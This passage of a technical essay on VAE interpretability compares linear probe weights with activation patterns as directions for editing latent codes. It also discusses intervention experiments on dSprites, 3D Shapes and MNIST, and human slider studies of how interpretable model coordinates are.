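Suppose the probe predicts an increase of 0.8 pixels but the decoded digits become only 0.2 pixels thicker. The decoder may be shrinking differences in thickness in general. To check, the researcher can regress the thickness of the reconstructed digits on the thickness of the originals, as in the earlier test for compression. A slope of about 0.25 would explain the shortfall. If the slope is close to 1, the decoder can produce thick digits, but moving along the probe's direction is a poor way to get them.

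Large steps can also take the code into regions the encoder never uses. Leeb and colleagues compared two routes between two codes in a β-VAE trained on 3D Shapes. Codes along the straight route decoded to blurry, unrealistic walls, while a curved route that stayed near the codes of real images avoided this. A result that holds only for small steps is still evidence about the decoder, but only near the starting codes.

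### Why the best direction for reading may be wrong for changing

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains the underlying problem, which is that the weights of a linear model both amplify the signal of interest and cancel whatever interferes with it. In one of its examples, two experimental conditions differ only in the first of two recorded signals, but the best linear classifier gives the second signal twice the weight of the first because the second helps to cancel noise. Cancelling the noise raises the correlation with the condition from 0.83 to 0.92.

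Their simplest example applies directly to a VAE in which the first coordinate equals thickness plus slant and the second equals slant alone, with both concepts standardised and uncorrelated. The probe for thickness subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. A step along these weights that raises the predicted thickness by 1 adds 0.5 to the first coordinate and subtracts 0.5 from the second. If the decoder inverts the code correctly, the digit becomes thicker by the predicted amount, but it also leans half a standard deviation further to the left. Adding 1 to the first coordinate alone would thicken the digit without changing its slant.

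Haufe and colleagues give a formula for the second kind of direction, which they call an activation pattern. With Σ as the covariance matrix of the codes and ĉ as the probe's prediction,

a = Σw / Var(ĉ).

Adding Δ·a to a code also raises the prediction by Δ. For a least-squares probe, Σw equals the covariance of each coordinate with the concept, so the vector a points in the direction the code moves, on average, as the concept increases. In the example, this is the correct direction, (1, 0).

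The two directions coincide if the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, because Σ is then a multiple of the identity matrix and multiplying w by it changes only the length of w. Haufe and colleagues mention the first condition, and the second follows from the formula. The sampled codes of a VAE roughly meet both conditions if their overall distribution matches the standard normal prior. Mean codes often have unequal variances, because the means of inactive coordinates hardly vary.

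This can produce the shortfall in the thickness example. Suppose the probe on mean codes has a weight of 0.4 for an active coordinate whose mean has a variance of 1, and a weight of 0.7 for an inactive coordinate whose mean has a variance of 0.01, and the two means are uncorrelated. The inactive coordinate then supplies only 3% of the variance of the predictions, but the probe's direction points mostly along it.

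| Direction of the step | Change in the active coordinate | Change in the inactive coordinate | Predicted change in thickness | Measured change if the decoder ignores the inactive coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe weights, w | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.8 px | 0.20 px |
| Activation pattern, a | 1.94 | 0.03 | 0.8 px | 0.78 px |

Dropping inactive coordinates before fitting the probe would have solved the problem as well.

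*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) tests the two kinds of direction in image classifiers. The researchers inserted known concepts into images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and used the resulting change in the network's internal state as the true direction for each image. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, on three datasets, the activation pattern was closer to this direction than the weights of a linear classifier were. As expected, the weights were better at separating images with and without the concept. The experiment tests how an encoder responds to a changed image. It can't show how a decoder would respond to a changed code, because these networks have no decoder.

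When concepts are correlated, moving the code along the activation pattern for one concept can also change the others. Suppose size and thickness have a correlation of 0.8 and each has its own coordinate. The probe for thickness then uses only the thickness coordinate, which is the right one to move. The activation pattern also includes the size coordinate, with a weight of 0.8, because thicker digits are larger on average, so moving along it enlarges the digit. Regressing the code on all the measured concepts together, instead of on thickness alone, removes this side effect.

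### A direction for shoe height

Participants in a 2022 research sprint looked for a direction for shoe height by editing an image. They trained two VAEs on Fashion-MNIST, each with 20 coordinates. The smaller model usually used five of them and the larger one ten. They took a picture of a shoe, rounded its pixel values to remove texture, and made a copy with two white pixels added on top. They used the difference between the two images' codes as their direction.

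When they moved an ordinary shoe's encoding along this direction and decoded the result, the smaller VAE produced a taller shoe, at least roughly, and the larger VAE produced one that was both taller and brighter. They then found a direction for brightness and tried to make the two directions perpendicular, but moving along the brightness direction still made the shoe taller. They judged height and brightness by eye rather than measuring them.

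Two directions in the code can be perpendicular and still affect the same property of the image. Suppose a step along the height direction raises height by 1 and brightness by 0.5, and a step along the brightness direction raises brightness by 1 and height by 0.3. One step along the first minus half a step along the second then raises height by 0.85 and leaves brightness unchanged, whatever the angle between them. To find this combination, the researcher has to measure how each step changes the decoded image. The combination works only where the effects are nearly linear, so the researcher also has to check it on other shoes.

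### When a VAE keeps information that its decoder does not use

The KL penalty discourages the encoder from keeping information that the decoder does not use, so one could argue that the intervention is unnecessary. For a coordinate whose mean has a variance of 0.99 and whose noise has a variance of 0.01, the penalty averages 2.3 nats per image.

This argument is reasonable for strong signals in a well-trained, unsupervised VAE, but it has two gaps. Faint signals in inactive coordinates add almost nothing to the penalty, as the example with 0.01 times the slant showed. The penalty also applies to coordinates, not to named concepts. If a probe for size succeeds only because the code contains thickness, the decoder may use all of that information to draw the stroke, but moving the code will change the size only as much as a thicker stroke does.

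The argument also fails if a training objective other than reconstruction favors keeping a concept in the code. For example, when training includes a loss for predicting the concept from the code, the encoder may keep the concept despite the 2.3-nat penalty, even if the decoder doesn't use the coordinate. *Is Disentanglement enough?* (Pati, 2021) studied several such supervised VAEs for music. Supervision produced highly disentangled codes, but without a strong decoder these codes did not guarantee control over the attributes of the generated music.

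Unsupervised training does not guarantee that a part of the code has its intended role either. In *Evaluating Disentangled Representations for Controllable Music Generation*, Ibáñez-Martínez, Nkama and colleagues (2026) probed audio models designed to separate properties such as structure and timbre. They found that the contents of the parts often did not match what the designers had intended.

### Measuring generated digits

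Morpho-MNIST makes it possible to measure generated digits, which have no original image. Castro and colleagues used this to compare how their InfoGAN infers codes from images with how it generates digits from codes. They computed partial correlations between the inferred codes of test images and those images' measurements. They then sampled 1,000 codes, generated a digit from each, and computed the same correlations between the sampled codes and the generated digits' measurements.

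The two sets of correlations were almost indistinguishable. In both analyses, an InfoGAN trained on a mixture of plain, thinned and thickened digits had one continuous code associated mainly with thickness and another with slant. The second analysis is a kind of intervention, because the researchers chose the codes at random and the digits could not have influenced them.

However, an InfoGAN explicitly trains its inference network to recover the codes of generated digits, whereas a VAE trains its encoder on real images. Agreement between the two directions is therefore less surprising in an InfoGAN than it would be in a VAE.

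The same experiment is easy to run on a VAE. The researcher draws codes from the prior, decodes them, measures each concept in the resulting digits, and regresses it on the codes. Because the coordinates of these codes are independent and have equal variance, the direction for reading a concept is also the direction for changing it, and each weight estimates the average effect of one coordinate on the decoded concept. The researcher can then compare these weights with those of the original probe to see whether the encoder and decoder treat the concept in the same way.

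Castro and colleagues measured samples from a β-VAE with 64 coordinates, though for a different purpose. The measurements of 10,000 decoded digits did not differ significantly from those of real test digits (p = 0.31), while the same test clearly showed that digits from a generative adversarial network with a two-dimensional code were less varied. The β-VAE's decoder could therefore draw digits with a realistic range of thickness and slant. This comparison does not show which coordinates control them.

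### Interventions on VAEs

Leeb and colleagues replaced one coordinate of a VAE at a time with a random value, decoded the result, and encoded the new image again. For each pair of coordinates j and k, they recorded how much changing j changed the re-encoded value of k. They scaled these measurements so that a coordinate's response to its own change is close to 1 if the encoder recovers the new value almost exactly, and close to 0 if the change has no detectable effect, which often means that the coordinate has collapsed.

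In a β-VAE with β = 4 and 24 coordinates, trained on 3D Shapes, coordinate 4 helped predict the object's scale, but scale responded mainly to changes in coordinate 20. Changing coordinate 20 also changed the re-encoded value of coordinate 4, but changing coordinate 4 did not change that of coordinate 20. A researcher who relied on prediction alone would have wrongly attributed scale partly to coordinate 4.

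Leeb and colleagues also built a causal disentanglement score from these interventions and compared it with the DCI score, which uses predictions. The causal score was higher in all eight models, by 0.03 to 0.14. They suggest that DCI penalises correlations that have no causal effect. But the two scores also use different formulas, so the gap is only weak evidence for this explanation. For example, a coordinate that divides its importance 0.8 to 0.2 between two of six factors scores 0.76 by their formula and 0.72 by DCI's.

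Re-encoding needs no labels, but it relies on the encoder to measure changes in the decoded image. It misses any change the encoder cannot detect, and the encoder may assign a misleading code to an unfamiliar decoded image. Measuring the image directly avoids both problems where a tool like Morpho-MNIST exists.

### Area in dSprites

To study the decoder without moving the code, Sugiura trained a small network for each concept to predict it from decoded dSprites images. The gradient of that prediction with respect to the code shows how a tiny change in each coordinate would affect the prediction. He computed the gradient for many images and used PCA to measure how much of its variation lies in one direction. The score is the variance in the leading direction divided by the average variance in the other nine, so a score of 1 would mean the variance is spread evenly.

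| Concept | R² of the probe | Concentration score | Leading direction's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 0.958 | 17.48 | 66% |
| Vertical position | 0.909 | 14.27 | 61% |
| Scale | 0.818 | 11.22 | 55% |
| Distance from the centre | 0.844 | 10.47 | 54% |
| Perimeter | 0.933 | 8.92 | 50% |
| Area | 0.962 | 6.29 | 41% |

The shares are calculated from scores averaged over three seeds. Area has the highest R² and the lowest concentration. Sugiura concludes that area is easy to predict but probably hard to control with a single direction. This is plausible because area depends on both the scale and the type of shape.

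The evidence is thin, however. It comes from an unreviewed student report, which states that it did not test control by intervening on the code. The score is also flawed because PCA subtracts the average gradient first. If a concept rose at the same rate along one coordinate for every image, its gradient would be constant and PCA would have no variation to analyse, even though the concept would be very easy to control. Area could likewise have a strong, steady effect in one direction and only minor variation scattered over the others. Moving codes along the probe's direction for area and counting the white pixels in the decoded images would show whether that direction controls area in these models.

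### Whether people can use the code

Even a successful intervention tests only concepts the researcher chose in advance. If thickness has a high R² and the decoder responds to it, the code is interpretable to someone who already knows which direction to look at and what to measure. Finding out whether people can make sense of the code on their own requires an experiment with human participants.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a task for testing whether people understand a model's coordinates. A participant sees two images, both decoded from codes, and has one slider for each coordinate of the first image's code. The participant moves the sliders until the first image matches the second. The images had to agree on 90% of the active pixels on dSprites and 75% on MNIST. Participants could skip a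 question after actively trying for 30 seconds on dSprites or 45 seconds on MNIST. People who understand what each slider does should need less trial and error.

The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed data from 15 for each condition. All the models in the table had five coordinates, and some of the MNIST models also had a digit selector or category. On dSprites, the researchers included a decoder that took the true factors as input.

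| Dataset | Model | Questions solved | Rated difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Ordinary autoencoder | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | Decoder with the true factors | 75% | 4.2 |
| MNIST | Ordinary autoencoder | 38% | 5.6 |
| MNIST | VAE | 40% | 5.9 |
| MNIST | InfoGAN | 51% | 5.7 |
| MNIST | β-TCVAE | 62% | 5.0 |
| MNIST | β-TCVAE trained with digit labels | 73% | 3.4 |

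On dSprites, the VAE's results were between those of the other two models, though its differences from them were only marginally significant. On MNIST, people did barely better with the VAE than with an ordinary autoencoder. The clearest improvement came from a model that let them select the digit separately and use the sliders for style.

Participants' comments in a smaller think-aloud study help to explain the results. One person was confused to find that two sliders of the dSprites VAE moved the shape diagonally. A purely linear mixture like this would not affect a probe on the whole code, but a person with one slider per coordinate has to work out how to combine the sliders.

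Ross and colleagues also tried a task that looked easier. Participants saw example images for low, medium and high values of a coordinate and had to say which group a new image belonged to. On a dataset of curves made from a line and a sine wave, they answered 81% of questions correctly for the autoencoder and only 65% for a model with the true factors. The participants who thought aloud had matched pictures without trying to understand the coordinates, which is a reason for caution about using rows of decoded images as evidence of interpretability.

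The slider task has weaknesses too. Eight of the ten people who thought aloud on MNIST complained that the overlap score did not match their impression of similarity. The MNIST results also exclude anyone who solved none of the seven questions. With ten coordinates, the researchers kept 88% of participants for the model trained with digit labels but 42% for the autoencoder, so the exclusion probably made the models that people found harder to use look better than they were.

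The experiment tested coordinates rather than probe directions, and did not report a probe's R². A researcher could test probe directions by giving people unlabelled sliders for them and for random directions, and asking what each slider changes. Separately, the researcher could show people pairs of digits, ask which is thicker or leans further, and compare the answers with Morpho-MNIST's measurements. People would probably disagree with its slant measurement for the upright 7.

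People may also name concepts that the researcher did not think of. When Ross and colleagues let participants label the sliders, five people gave one slider of the label-trained β-TCVAE names related to rotation or skew, which fits the usual notion of slant. But four different people gave one slider of the plain β-TCVAE the labels "thickness", "closedness", "0-1" and "2-0". None of the Morpho-MNIST measurements captures closedness, but a researcher could measure it, for example by the size of the gap between the ends of a stroke, and then fit a probe for it.
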